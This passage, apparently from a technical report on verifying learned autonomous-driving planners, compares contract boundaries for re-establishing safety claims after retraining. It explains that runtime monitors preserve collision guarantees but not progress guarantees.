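| Boundary | What engineers must establish again after retraining the driving model | Can the contract include progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Object list in a modular car | The contract of the retrained component | Yes |
| Decoded heads | The accuracy of the heads and the plan's dependence on them | Yes, if that dependence is proved |
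| Trajectory | Nothing for the collision claim, if the checker is separate | No |
| Certificate | Nothing for the collision claim, if the monitor is unchanged | No |
| Whole system | All test results | Yes, as a probability |

The trajectory and certificate boundaries suit companies that update their models often, because the collision claim remains valid after each update. Engineers would still have to measure how often the checker rejects the new model's plans.

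Neither boundary guarantees that the car makes progress. If a driving model always proposed a path that would cause a collision, the fallback would keep the car stationary and the collision contract would still hold. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on such filters concerns local safety, such as avoiding collisions, rather than whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

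A progress guarantee needs assumptions of its own. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) has an example that combines a limit on distance with a requirement to keep moving forward, which the vehicle can meet only if the road is repeatedly clear. Someone must also guarantee that the planner moves forward when the road is clear. If the model exposes no perception output, the available evidence for that comes from testing, as in ScenicProver's second example, where a simulated drone must keep clear of a wall and the ground but move closer whenever it is too far away.
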